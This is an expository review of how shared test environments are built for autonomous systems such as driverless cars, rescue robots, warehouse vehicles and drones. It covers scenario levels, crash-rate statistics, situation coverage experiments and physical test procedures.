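# Standard test environments for comparing and stress-testing autonomous systems

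## What a shared test is and why it is used

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over time without step-by-step human direction. Examples include driverless cars, mobile robots, drones and software agents. In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers and questioned engineers from several industries. They found no universal definition, but broad agreement that such a system performs tasks in an unstructured environment without supervision, and that it can be purely software. They also found no settled standards for testing these systems. To judge how well a system behaves, or whether it behaves better than a rival, people often build a shared test context, which is a fixed specification of situations, equipment, procedure and scoring applied in the same way to several systems.

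In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how a driverless car responds when a car from the next lane moves over in front of it, close and perhaps slower. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. They treated the driverless car as a black box and could not command its speed, so they controlled only the gap between the cars when the lane change begins and the difference between their speeds. The other car then holds its speed and changes lanes on a sine-shaped path, whatever the driverless car does. The team extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded driving to learn which gaps and speeds occur in traffic. They chose 36 combinations from the range these covered, sampling the difficult ones most densely. They left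 out cut-ins that need almost no response and those where no driver could avoid a collision. They ran each case three times. A collision in any run fails the case, and one failed case fails the whole cut-in test.

Every shared test context has the same parts as this test, though their names vary. Autoware is the system under test, while the other car is only an actor. The situation is the cut-in, with its gap and speeds. The equipment is the simulator and the model of the track. The procedure specifies how a run begins, what the other car does and how many times to repeat the run. The pass rule is that no run may end in a collision.

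A tester who changes any of these parts may get a different verdict on the same car. Autoware passed all 36 cases, but Liu and colleagues judged that it over-reacted in 81% of them. A car that brakes much harder or earlier than the drivers around it expect risks being hit from behind. Autoware could have failed under a pass rule that penalized excessive caution.

### From a description to a runnable test

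Engineers can discuss a situation described as "a car cuts in ahead of the driverless car", but they need much more detail to test it. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of detail that most of the field has since adopted. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, using an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and their ranges, such as a range of gaps in metres or a range of speed differences. It may also include how often each value occurs, or conditions that link parameters, such as that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, and it is the only kind that can be run.

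If a concrete scenario has a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the driverless car must slow down by at least 0.8 metres per second every second to avoid a collision. This figure is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, with no allowance for reaction time. Doubling the closing speed quadruples the required deceleration, to 3.3 metres per second every second. Both cases come from one logical scenario and have the same description in words, but the first is routine and the second requires firm braking. Liu and colleagues graded their cases by this required deceleration, comparing it with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins.

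Menzel and colleagues turn a concrete scenario into a test case by adding the test infrastructure and the behaviour the tester expects from the system. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, calls for more documentation, including a unique identifier, the configuration of the system, the environmental conditions, and the variations in behaviour the tester will accept.

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) points out that under the 2018 definitions, a "concrete scenario" could mean either the starting conditions alone or the whole sequence of events. The difference matters for shared tests because a tester cannot fix the whole sequence in advance when the system under test chooses its own actions. For example, two driverless cars given the same cut-in diverge within a second or so. One brakes early and avoids a close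 encounter, while the other holds its speed and ends up a metre from the bumper ahead. The two runs share only the starting conditions and the rules that govern other road users. The paper therefore uses separate terms for the specification before a run and the record of what happened in it. Both now have machine-readable formats in OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard language, which one car manufacturer has used to write logical scenarios for automated lane keeping, derived from a United Nations regulation.

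Testers also have to decide which situations are fair. Every system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to work. For the Autoware trial, this was city streets in the United States with a 30 mph speed limit, in daytime and in sunny or cloudy weather. A crash in snow would not count against a system with that domain. Good results in sunshine also provide no evidence of how well the system drives at night. A fair comparison of two systems can use only conditions that are in both of their domains.

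### Why ordinary operation is a poor basis for comparison

The obvious alternative to a shared test is to let each system do its job and count what goes wrong. Real operation has the great advantage of being indisputably realistic, but it has two serious weaknesses as a measure.

One reason to use a shared test is that systems in ordinary use meet different conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its own crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The human estimates are about 2.03 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix and 7.25 in San Francisco. A fleet with 3 such crashes per million miles would have a rate about 50% higher than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but less than half that of human drivers in San Francisco. Dividing crashes by miles does not remove this difference. *When Compliance Data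 Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of such a comparison also depends on geography, operating conditions and how the analyst built the human benchmark. Waymo adjusts its benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but says it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day.

An operator can also accumulate miles on easy roads. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns of "low value" driving, such as laps of empty roads. When something goes wrong in traffic, engineers often cannot recreate it. Song and colleagues list the difficulty of recording and replicating failures, especially fatal crashes and near misses, among the main obstacles to testing.

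The other weakness is that serious failures are rare, and here simple arithmetic shows how large the problem is. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in any given mile, and that the outcome of one mile has no bearing on the next. The chance of covering n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean run of n miles became implausible? Taking one chance in twenty as the limit of plausibility, set

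(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives pn ≈ 3 (the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996). After n miles without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n miles without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

Liu and colleagues use a human rate of 3.00 crashes of all kinds per million miles, from five years of Michigan records. Three divided by that rate is one million miles, which is about how far a driverless car must travel without a crash before its developer can claim, with 95% confidence, that it crashes no more often than people do. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated a distance of 275 million miles for deaths, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving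 day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

A clean run is also a harsh demand. A car exactly as safe as the average human would complete the million miles without a crash only one time in twenty. A car twice as safe would manage it about 22% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. Each crash along the way lengthens the course: after one, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the car needs nearly 1.6 million miles to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock went on to calculate what it would take to measure a rate with some precision, or to show a real improvement on human drivers. Their results, with the time for the same 100-car fleet, are these:

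| Kind of failure, with the human rate | To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures (95% confidence) | To know a rate of this size to within 20% (95% confidence) | To show a rate 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million miles, 12.5 years | 8.8 billion miles, 400 years | 11 billion miles, 500 years |
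| Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | 3.9 million miles, 2 months | 125 million miles, 5.7 years | 161 million miles, 7.3 years |
| Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) | 1.6 million miles, 1 month | 51 million miles, 2.3 years | 65 million miles, 3 years |

The exact figures depend on what is counted. The blog Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That raises the requirement from 275 million miles to 291 million. The choice matters more for crashes in general. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports an earlier calculation by Smith that requires only 725,000 miles without a crash, even at 99% confidence, because it assumes that people crash once every 160,000 miles, about three times as often as in Kalra and Paddock's police-reported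 figures. Neither calculation makes it practical to prove a low death rate by test driving before release.

The arithmetic also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the run. New software can change how a car behaves in any situation it has already driven through, so strictly the count restarts at zero with each change. The 100-car fleet could drive a million miles in about 17 days, so a developer with a release every few months could repeat the crash count each time if the cars had no crashes, but would never finish the count for deaths.

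It may be unreasonable to discard all the old miles. A contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, on a system safety mailing list, thought the case in which nothing changes was useful mainly as a check on overconfident claims. Developers take precautions that give some confidence in a car before it first moves, so the more realistic question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. This criticism is fair, and it reduces the number of miles needed. It also means that the argument for safety relies more on evidence from before the driving, much of which has to come from tests.

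Large fleets have since weakened the practical side of the argument. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, a distance that would take the imaginary fleet about ten years. It also reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. These are the company's own figures, though a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance. But Waymo gathered those miles by carrying passengers, after somebody had decided that the cars were safe enough. A new company with fifty cars has no such record, and neither does a warehouse robot or a drone on its first contract.

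A shared test avoids both weaknesses by design. Every system faces the same cut-ins, the difficult ones occur far more often than on the road, and testers can repeat all 108 runs the morning after a software change. However, the results cover only the situations the designers included.

### Four uses that need different tests

People build shared tests to find faults, compare systems, set a minimum standard, and support certification. One test does not serve all four purposes. The Autoware trial shows why a good result on one test is not necessarily a good result in general.

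*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test, modelled on the human driving test, checks separate skills such as responding to a cut-in. The Driving Intelligence Test sends the car on whole trips through simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes. Autoware passed the cut-in test and five of the thirteen other skills, but on whole trips it crashed about 3 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. These results are compatible because a car can handle cut-ins and still hit pedestrians. In the test with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, 79% of cases ended in a collision.

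Even for cut-ins alone, passing the test is weak evidence about how often the car will crash. If the 108 clean runs had been independent random samples of real cut-ins, the 3/n rule would exclude only crash rates above about 3% per cut-in, and a rate just below that would still be dreadful on a busy road. But the designers deliberately over-represented hard cases and ran each case three times, so the runs were neither random nor independent. The designers claim 95% confidence in the skill itself, assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones, and they count a narrower range of cases as similar when the case is harder. That is a sensible approach for a skills test.

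Someone looking for faults in a particular system wants to find the cases it fails, and has no reason to stop at a fixed list. The simulated traffic in the Driving Intelligence Test adapts to the car being tested. It revealed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that nobody had listed and that the developers then fixed. But because the traffic adapts, each car faces a different test, so a raw count of failures cannot be used to rank two systems.

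To compare systems, a tester needs the same cases for all of them, and the cases must vary enough in difficulty to separate the systems. If every system passes, the test cannot rank them. The Michigan team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with the company's Full Self-Driving software on the physical track, and it passed both of the skills they tried. That may satisfy a minimum standard, but a buyer could not use it to judge whether the Tesla was better than another car that also passed.

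The cases in a minimum standard must be possible to pass, the pass rule must be clear enough to survive a dispute, and both should stay unchanged long enough for manufacturers to design to them. This makes a minimum standard poor at finding unknown faults, because developers know the cases in advance and have usually dealt with them. Certification is the most demanding use. An authority that has to approve a system needs evidence about its entire operational design domain, some reason to believe that simulator results hold on the road, and a safety case, which is a structured argument linking the evidence to the claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A single test suite can supply only part of that evidence.

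### Crash tests and rescue robots

The best-known shared tests produce the star ratings that car buyers see. The New Car Assessment Program in the United States rates how well cars protect people in a crash, as well as technologies that help to avoid one, such as automatic emergency braking. Europe and China run similar programmes, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also evaluates cars in the United States. All of them put different cars through the same predefined tests. A car makes no decisions in a crash test and only one in an emergency-braking test. Liu and colleagues think these programmes are inadequate for driverless cars, because each test checks whether one safety feature works and none assesses how the car drives.

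The problem of general behaviour arose earlier, and on a smaller budget, with robots for emergency services. Bomb squads and rescue teams wanted machines that could climb rubble, open doors and search collapsed buildings while people stayed at a safe distance, but they had no common way to tell whether a robot was capable or had just been demonstrated well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory, worked on test methods with a committee of ASTM International, a standards organisation. They tested the methods on real robots at RoboCup Rescue, a competition that started in Austin in 2000, was held in a different city each year through 2019, and was held remotely in 2021.

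ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) describes how the competition works. At Nagoya in 2017, the organisers arranged more than 35 ground and aerial tests across a 400-square-metre maze. The ground tests fall into four groups: manoeuvring, mobility over rough terrain, dexterity, and exploration with mapping. A robot first repeats each task many times to establish its reliability, while its operator works remotely, out of sight of the apparatus. The organisers combine the tasks into longer searches for simulated victims only after these trials. The apparatus comes in three sizes, with passages 120, 60 and 30 centimetres wide, and local hosts can buy the materials and build it themselves. By 2017 there were 15 such facilities worldwide, and testers had tested more than 100 robots with these methods, from small throwable machines to one weighing 400 kilograms.

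Because anyone could rebuild the tests, the equipment stayed in use after the competitions ended. Local responders kept it to choose which robots to buy, to train on them and to measure operators' proficiency for licensing. After one championship, NIST hosted the bomb squad of the Washington transit police for training on the same apparatus. The squad brought two newly bought robots of a model that had won an award at the 2006 competition in Bremen. Unlike the cut-in test, these tests also measure the operator. Many of the robots work partly or wholly under remote control, so the system under test is the robot together with the person steering it, and a poor score may call for more training rather than a better robot.

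For the competition's remote edition in 2021, the organisers planned to award gold, silver and bronze certificates on a normalised scale. They expected to set the thresholds, as usual, from the average or best performance in each set of tests. A gold certificate would therefore show how a robot compared with the other entrants, and a squad that needed an arm able to lift a particular weight would still have to check the lifting score.

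## Choosing the situations to test

The situations chosen for the cut-in test and the rescue-robot mazes determined much of what their results could show. To choose situations for a new test, the tester usually lists the conditions of the operational design domain, writes logical scenarios for them, sets a range for each parameter, and chooses the concrete cases to run.

Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, chose situations for testing a car at a T-junction in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They took eight driving conditions from published lists and divided each into six values: road friction, cloud, wind, rain, standing water, wetness, fog density and fog distance. In their logical scenario, a second car crosses the first car's path in one of 12 ways, depending on where each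 car enters and leaves. One concrete scenario might have the second car coming from the left in light rain and heavy fog. They left out roundabouts, pedestrians and cyclists to keep the number of combinations manageable.

*Road vehicles* (ISO 34502, 2022) sets out a similar procedure for automated driving on motorways. It starts a step earlier, with a safety test objective, which is a property that the tests must demonstrate. The objective can be a limit on how often something goes wrong, such as fewer than one wrongly perceived object in a given number of hours. It can also be a comparison with a reference driver, such as preventing every accident that a competent and careful human would prevent. The tester then defines the space of relevant scenarios and looks in it for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. Any scenario with at least one risk factor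 counts as critical and goes into a catalogue. Finally, the tester derives test scenarios that cover the space, assigns each concrete one to a test platform, runs them, and combines the results into an overall judgement. The standard leaves misuse, cybersecurity and the interaction between driver and machine to other documents.

This analysis starts from the traffic rather than the car, so testers can reuse it for any system that drives in the same scenario space, which makes it well suited to a shared test. However, it covers only general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view. It leaves out the weaknesses of a particular car's object recognition, which engineers have to find by analysing the system itself. ISO also notes that the most dangerous parameter values still depend on details such as the number and positions of the sensors. A fixed list of concrete cases may therefore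 test one car's blind spot but not another's.

### Where scenarios come from

Recorded driving is the best source for realistic ranges and frequencies, as in the 11,701 cut-ins behind the Autoware test, but most of it is uneventful. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check what a collection of recordings contains. It uses a list of 95 types of conflict from SHRP2, an American study of people driving cars fitted with instruments. The types include rear-end conflicts, turns across another car's path and loss of traction. People first label ten-second clips with the conflicts they contain. A vision-language model learns from these labels and produces many more, and a small program then learns to reproduce the model's labels, including any errors, from data that the car's perception software has already computed. Many of the 95 types are scarce in recordings because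 they are rare on the road, so test designers have to construct examples of them.

Crash reports focus on events that ordinary recordings lack. Tahir and Alexander chose a junction partly because about 30% of road accidents happen at junctions. But crash reports describe the mistakes of human drivers, and an autonomous system can fail where a person would have no difficulty. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, give an example that few accident databases will contain, in which a courier robot meets two people carrying a large sheet of glass along a corridor. The robot detects both people but mistakes the glass for a gap between them and drives into it.

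Expert hazard analysis can include harm that has not yet happened, but only if the experts think of the case. In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) imagine a courier robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a pile-up, expecting to stop on the grass. But snow covers the grass, and the robot slides towards a group of children with a sledge. An analyst could list ice, grass and children separately and still overlook the combination. Alexander and colleagues add that hazard analysis is mostly manual work on paper, which does not scale well to complex combinations of events.

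Experts also find it hard to estimate the ranges and frequencies of parameters such as the distance at which cars cut in. Weber, Frerichs and Eberle, in *Which Scenarios Need to be Tested to Ensure Automated Driving Safety*, obtained these by simulating traffic on 3.7 kilometres of a motorway junction at Frankfurt, and concluded that predicting them from expert knowledge would be extremely challenging.

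Traffic rules are public and apply to every car, which helps when a manufacturer disputes a result. But they contain only what their writers thought to regulate, and they often rely on human judgement to fill the gaps. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) gives the example of overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions this, tests derived from the requirements will not include it, and the software may have no logic for it either. Obeying the rules also does not guarantee a safe outcome. In one of Tahir and Alexander's runs, the car under test and another car both drove correctly until the other car suddenly turned into the car under test.

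Designers can combine crash reports, recordings and hazard analysis because each source misses different things. They may use crash reports to find a junction worth testing, take realistic speeds for it from recordings, and use hazard analysis to add an obstacle such as a pane of glass.

### Writing scenarios in a formal language

A formal language removes much of the ambiguity of a scenario described in words. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) shows an overtaking scenario written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, the more abstract of the two OpenSCENARIO languages. One car starts 10 to 20 metres behind another in the same lane and moves to the lane on the left. It gets 1 to 10 metres ahead, then returns to the original lane 5 to 10 metres in front of the other car. The description specifies what must be true at the start and end of each stage but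 leaves the exact speeds and paths open, so many runs can satisfy it.

OpenSCENARIO XML is a lower-level language in which the tester specifies how each run unfolds. Scenic, which is not part of the OpenSCENARIO family, is probabilistic. A tester can give a distribution for a quantity such as the starting gap, and the program samples from it to generate concrete scenes. Bartocci and colleagues consider both languages more laborious than OpenSCENARIO DSL because the tester still has to specify how the scenario is carried out.

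Software must turn the abstract description into something a simulator can run. ROADLOGIC is, according to its developers, the first open-source program to do this. Its solver first finds a sequence of manoeuvres that satisfies all the constraints. A motion planner then turns the sequence into paths that real cars could drive, and a monitor rejects any finished run that does not match the original description.

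The monitor is particularly useful when the system under test makes its own decisions. If that system controls the car that is supposed to overtake, it may stay behind, and the run ends safely without any overtaking. A tester who checked only for collisions would record a pass, but the monitor shows that the intended situation never occurred. The tester still has to decide which of the many valid runs to use, and how many, because the language doesn't specify either.

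### Too many combinations

Tahir and Alexander's T-junction has 12 encounters and eight conditions with six values each. The number of concrete scenarios is

12 × 6⁸ = 20,155,392.

One hundred runs took about two and a half hours on a desktop computer. At that rate, running every scenario would take 57 years, and adding one more condition with six values would raise this to about 345 years. Weber and colleagues identify 22 parameters that may affect a motorway cut-in, and estimate that there are about 8 × 10²³ concrete cases, which would take 25 million years to run at a billion per second.

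Testers can remove impossible combinations of conditions, such as bright sun at midnight. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) records which conditions depend on each other and discards contradictory combinations before building its list. This shortens the list but rarely makes it short enough.

Requiring every pair of values to occur together somewhere in the suite, but not every full combination, reduces the number of runs much more. Each run of the T-junction test combines nine choices, so it covers 36 pairs. Fewer than 170 well-chosen runs can include every pair, and they would take just over four hours. But such a suite may miss a fault that occurs only when heavy rain, low friction and a car from the left are combined.

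Testers can instead cover every group of three values, but the number of cases rises quickly. Weber and colleagues calculated that this takes 1.4 million cases for the motorway cut-in. They reduced the number to 30,000 by dividing the driving system into functions and testing these separately, which assumes that no faults arise from interactions between functions. Covering every group of ten values would still take 3 × 10¹² cases.

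Testers who can run only some scenarios need a way to rank them. A companion standard, ISO 34505 *Road vehicles* (2025), evaluates scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity. A ranking helps testers decide where to start, but not whether they have tested enough. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random testing cannot provide enough evidence however many miles a company simulates, and that the field has no coverage criteria to guide the choice of tests. Researchers at the University of York have been trying to develop such criteria for over a decade.

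### Sixty boxes

Programmers often measure how much of their code a set of tests has run. This measure cannot reveal missing code. If a robot has no code for handling snow, its tests can run every line without including snow. Alexander and colleagues therefore proposed situation coverage, which measures how much of a defined set of external situations the tests have covered.

Their example is a simulated car on a network of roads. To limit the number of junction shapes, they let roads leave a junction only to the north, east, south or west. Each of the four roads is either present or absent, and at least one must be present, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 shapes, from dead ends to crossroads. The car must also interact with four kinds of road user, namely cars, bicycles, heavy lorries and pedestrians. If each shape and each kind of road user only had to appear once, there would be 15 + 4 = 19 cases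 to cover, and a test suite could cover them all with lorries only at dead ends. Requiring every kind of road user at every shape of junction gives 15 × 4 = 60 cases. A suite that includes 45 of them has a coverage of 75%.

The tester also has to decide when to tick a box. The simplest rule is to tick it if the map contains both a crossroads and a lorry, but the car may never meet the lorry. Alexander and colleagues prefer to tick it only if the record of the run shows the car and the lorry interacting at the crossroads. This is awkward for a shared test, because two systems that take different routes through the same map will have different boxes ticked.

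Testing one case from a box is enough only if the system would pass every case in the box or fail every one. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis, and it is a strong assumption. At a crossroads, the car can enter by any of four roads and leave by any of the other three, giving it 12 possible routes. A lorry arriving by a different road has nine. The box for lorries at crossroads therefore contains 108 combinations of routes, before counting differences in speed and timing.

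Suppose the car's software makes no allowance for the length of a lorry. The car might turn right just as a lorry turns left, without leaving the lorry enough time to clear the junction or enough room for its rear wheels to swing out. This collision requires particular directions and close timing. If the lorry goes straight on and the car waits for it, the run ticks the same box without exposing the fault. A suite can therefore tick all 60 boxes and still miss the fault.

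### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Researchers can study this by putting known errors into the software, called seeding faults, and counting how many the tests expose. Hawkins and Alexander used this method on a simple simulated car that had to reach a target on a small road network. They classified maps by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the target to the previous junction. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6³ = 216 boxes.

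The coverage method generated 20,000 maps at random and ran only those that filled an empty box. The random method ran every map it generated, with the same amount of computing time. Both ran each map seven times, with a different seeded fault each time, and the researchers repeated the whole comparison five times. The coverage method filled about 80% of the boxes on average and the random method 36%, but both found all seven faults. A map chosen for coverage exposed only slightly more faults on average (5.05) than a random map (4.50).

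The gap was widest for two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. Filling the boxes for distant targets required long journeys, which give the car more chances to overtake, so journey length may account for part of the small advantage. In a further experiment that varied coverage, coverage was weakly linked to the share of runs that exposed a fault (r² = 0.17).

Hawkins and Alexander thought the faults they had seeded were too easy to find, since one in five random maps exposed all seven. The car was also unreliable without them. About a third of runs with no seeded fault included an accident, so a crash could be wrongly attributed to a fault. They expected coverage to be more useful for a mature system with subtler faults.

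Tahir and Alexander's T-junction experiment did not support coverage either. They compared random generation with a coverage-based generator that favoured the encounters and weather values it had used least. In 100 runs without seeded faults, the car crashed 30 times under either method. They then seeded three faults in the camera software, one at a time. Random generation produced 39, 24 and 10 additional crashes, while coverage produced 28, 21 and 7.

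Tahir and Alexander argue that coverage still gives more reliable failure rates for each encounter, because random generation can leave some encounters almost untested. This is true, but spreading 100 runs over 12 encounters gives only about eight runs per encounter. Three crashes in eight runs are compatible with a true crash rate between about 9% and 76%.

Proma and Alexander repeated the experiment with milder faults, expecting these to favour coverage. The normal software treats an object as a car when it is at least 70% certain. Tahir and Alexander had raised this threshold to 95%, and the new experiment raised it only to 80%. Random generation again exposed faults at least as well as coverage did, and they concluded that their version of situation coverage had no advantage. With one of the faults, the coverage runs produced 27 crashes, fewer than without any fault. The seeded fault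 is unlikely to have made the car safer, so random variation between runs was probably large compared with the effects they were trying to measure.

These experiments are a limited test of situation coverage, because the T-junction generator balanced the values of each condition separately and did not try to cover combinations, where the method is supposed to help. But they show that high coverage alone is not evidence that a suite will find faults.

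Alexander and colleagues had already described coverage in 2015 as a check on whether a test set is adequate, not as a sufficient guide for building one. A program that only has to fill boxes can do so with tests that are too easy to expose any problems. They suggested using coverage mainly to find gaps in tests chosen by other means, and testing each box perhaps ten times with different details. They compared it with the code coverage rule for aircraft software, which is also only one part of a wider safety effort. The choice of boxes also needs justification, such as past trouble with similar machines. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the claim for coverage much more modest. Coverage can reveal missing tests, but filling a box shows only that the system has faced at least one case of that kind.

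### Warehouse vehicles and a drone in a mine

More recent work from York applies the method to other machines. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) studied a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. Four yes-or-no conditions (a doorway, an obstacle, a person and another robot) give 16 situations. They also gave probabilities for moving from one situation to another, because a vehicle may cope with a person who is already in view and still hit one who suddenly appears. In their example, at each step, a vehicle with nothing around it has a 3% chance of encountering a person and a 5% chance of encountering another robot. Software can then calculate the risk of an accident from any starting situation. But the method drops situations that never occurred during testing, which removes the empty boxes that make a coverage grid useful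 as a check. Proma and colleagues acknowledge that the dropped situations may include rare and dangerous ones.

*SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) simulates a drone surveying an underground mine. The full description of the mine includes dust, methane, airflow, machinery and crew, and produces thousands of combinations. The paper reduces these to five yes-or-no conditions: whether the drone has to turn a corner, whether there is an obstacle, whether it must fly near a wall, whether it is dark, and whether a person is present. These give 2⁵ = 32 situations. The program generates situations at random, records which it has covered, and logs every collision and every failure to slow down near a person. In complete darkness, the drone used its depth camera to get round a corner and then hit a bar.

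They also chose their seeded faults more systematically than the earlier studies, using the guidewords of HAZOP, an established method of hazard analysis. For example, the guideword "late" led to a fault that delays the detection of people by three seconds. All three faults caused a safety violation that the program detected. This shows that the monitoring works, but not that coverage helped, because there was no other method to compare.

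*Targeting the Right Situations* (Proma, 2026) made such a comparison in the same simulator. Rules based on expert knowledge give each situation a risk score, which is high for a narrow, dark tunnel, for example. The method runs only situations that score above 0.7, so it is closer to a deliberate search for failures than to even coverage. Proma made five faulty versions of the flight software and ran each one ten times with the risk-based method and ten times with random generation. The risk-based method detected the fault in 48 of its 50 runs, and random generation detected it in 12 of 50.

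This is by far the largest difference in any of the York experiments, but it is hard to interpret because Proma reports no runs of the normal software in the same high-risk situations. The drone with the normal software crashed in the dark in the earlier study, so some of the 48 detections may be crashes that would have happened without the seeded fault. The method would also miss any fault that appears only in wide, well-lit tunnels, because it never flies the drone there.

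## Building the test environment and checking that it can be trusted

The drone that hit a bar in the dark was flying through a simulated mine. The simulator's designers chose how well the drone's depth camera works in darkness and how fast the drone responds to its controls, so the crash is evidence about a real drone only if those choices were realistic. After picking the situations to test, a tester next decides where to run them and how to check whether the results apply elsewhere.

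### Simulator, bench, track and field

Most research on test environments for robots concerns simulation. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers. Of the 59 that were mainly about the test environment, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world tests. Simulated runs are cheap and repeatable, and a crash damages no hardware, but friction, bending materials and noisy sensors are hard to simulate realistically.

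Engineers can vary how much of the real system they put into a virtual world. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues distinguish three approaches in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*. Model-in-the-loop testing uses a software model of the system, software-in-the-loop testing uses its real code, and hardware-in-the-loop testing runs that code on the computer that will go into the vehicle. Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal that the vehicle's processor is too slow to send a braking command in time, which a fast desktop machine would hide. On a closed track, the whole vehicle, the ground and the weather are real but the pedestrians are usually dummies, while in a field trial everything is real.

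| Where the test runs | Control | Cost of another run | Realism | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The tester sets every value | Computing time | Only as good as the models of sensors, tyres and people | None outside the computer, if the system is isolated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | As in simulation, but in real time | Time on a bench with the real hardware | Real computer, virtual surroundings | Very little |
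| Closed track | Good for speeds and positions, poor for weather and light | Staff, site, vehicle and dummies | Real vehicle and ground, artificial actors | Mainly to the test team and its equipment |
| Field trial | Very little | High, because useful events are rare | Complete | Reaches people who never agreed to take part |

Testers normally use several of these environments, running thousands of cases in simulation and a few on the track. This only works if the results are comparable. To rank Autoware's simulated results against the Tesla's results on the Mcity track, testers would first need evidence that the same test has the same outcome on the simulated track as on the real one.

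### Writing down a physical test

A test track has real physics, but conditions differ between sites and between days, so a written procedure has to fix the ones that could change the result. ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a University of Lincoln procedure for small and medium-sized farm robots, fixes many of them. The robot must first have passed separate tests for detecting obstacles and people. It then drives itself down a straight path, 10 to 20 metres long and 2 to 4 metres wide, at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and meets one obstacle. It should stop in one test and may steer round the obstacle in another.

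The obstacle can be a trolley, a cardboard box or a dummy. A standing dummy must be 1.6 to 1.8 metres tall and 0.4 to 0.6 metres wide, the dimensions of an upright adult. But the site is supposed to resemble a strawberry polytunnel, where pickers may well be crouching, and a robot that passes the test has not shown that it can detect them in that position.

The ground must be firm and dry, with a coefficient of friction (μ) between 0.6 and 1.0. Friction limits how hard a robot can brake, so from speed v it needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 1 metre per second, that is 8.5 centimetres on the most slippery ground permitted and 5.1 centimetres on the least slippery. The robot travels another 50 centimetres during the half second the procedure allows for its reaction, so friction hardly affects the outcome. For a vehicle travelling ten times as fast,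 the braking distances would be 8.5 and 5.1 metres, and differences in friction within the permitted range could determine whether it passed.

For robots that use cameras, the light must be between 100 and 1,000 lux, a range taken from an ISO standard for service robots. Direct sunlight is tens of thousands of lux, so the test leaves out the glare and hard shadows of a bright day, when a farm robot is likely to be working.

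The moving obstacle is a dummy that enters the path at up to 1 metre per second, five seconds before the robot arrives. Fixing the time rather than the distance gives slow and fast robots the same warning. The warning is generous, because a robot travelling at full speed is still 5 metres away and needs about 0.6 metres to react and stop. However, a dummy that crosses at 1 metre per second without stopping will clear even the widest path before the robot reaches it. To make the robot respond to the dummy, the tester must slow it down or stop it in the path, and two sites could do this differently while both following the procedure.

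To pass, a robot must:

- detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials
- begin to respond within half a second of detecting it
- keep at least 300 millimetres away
- stop within 50 millimetres of the calculated point
- never collide

Reaction time starts when the robot detects the obstacle. A robot that detects the obstacle late but then brakes promptly will therefore get a good reaction time, and only the clearance will reveal the late detection.

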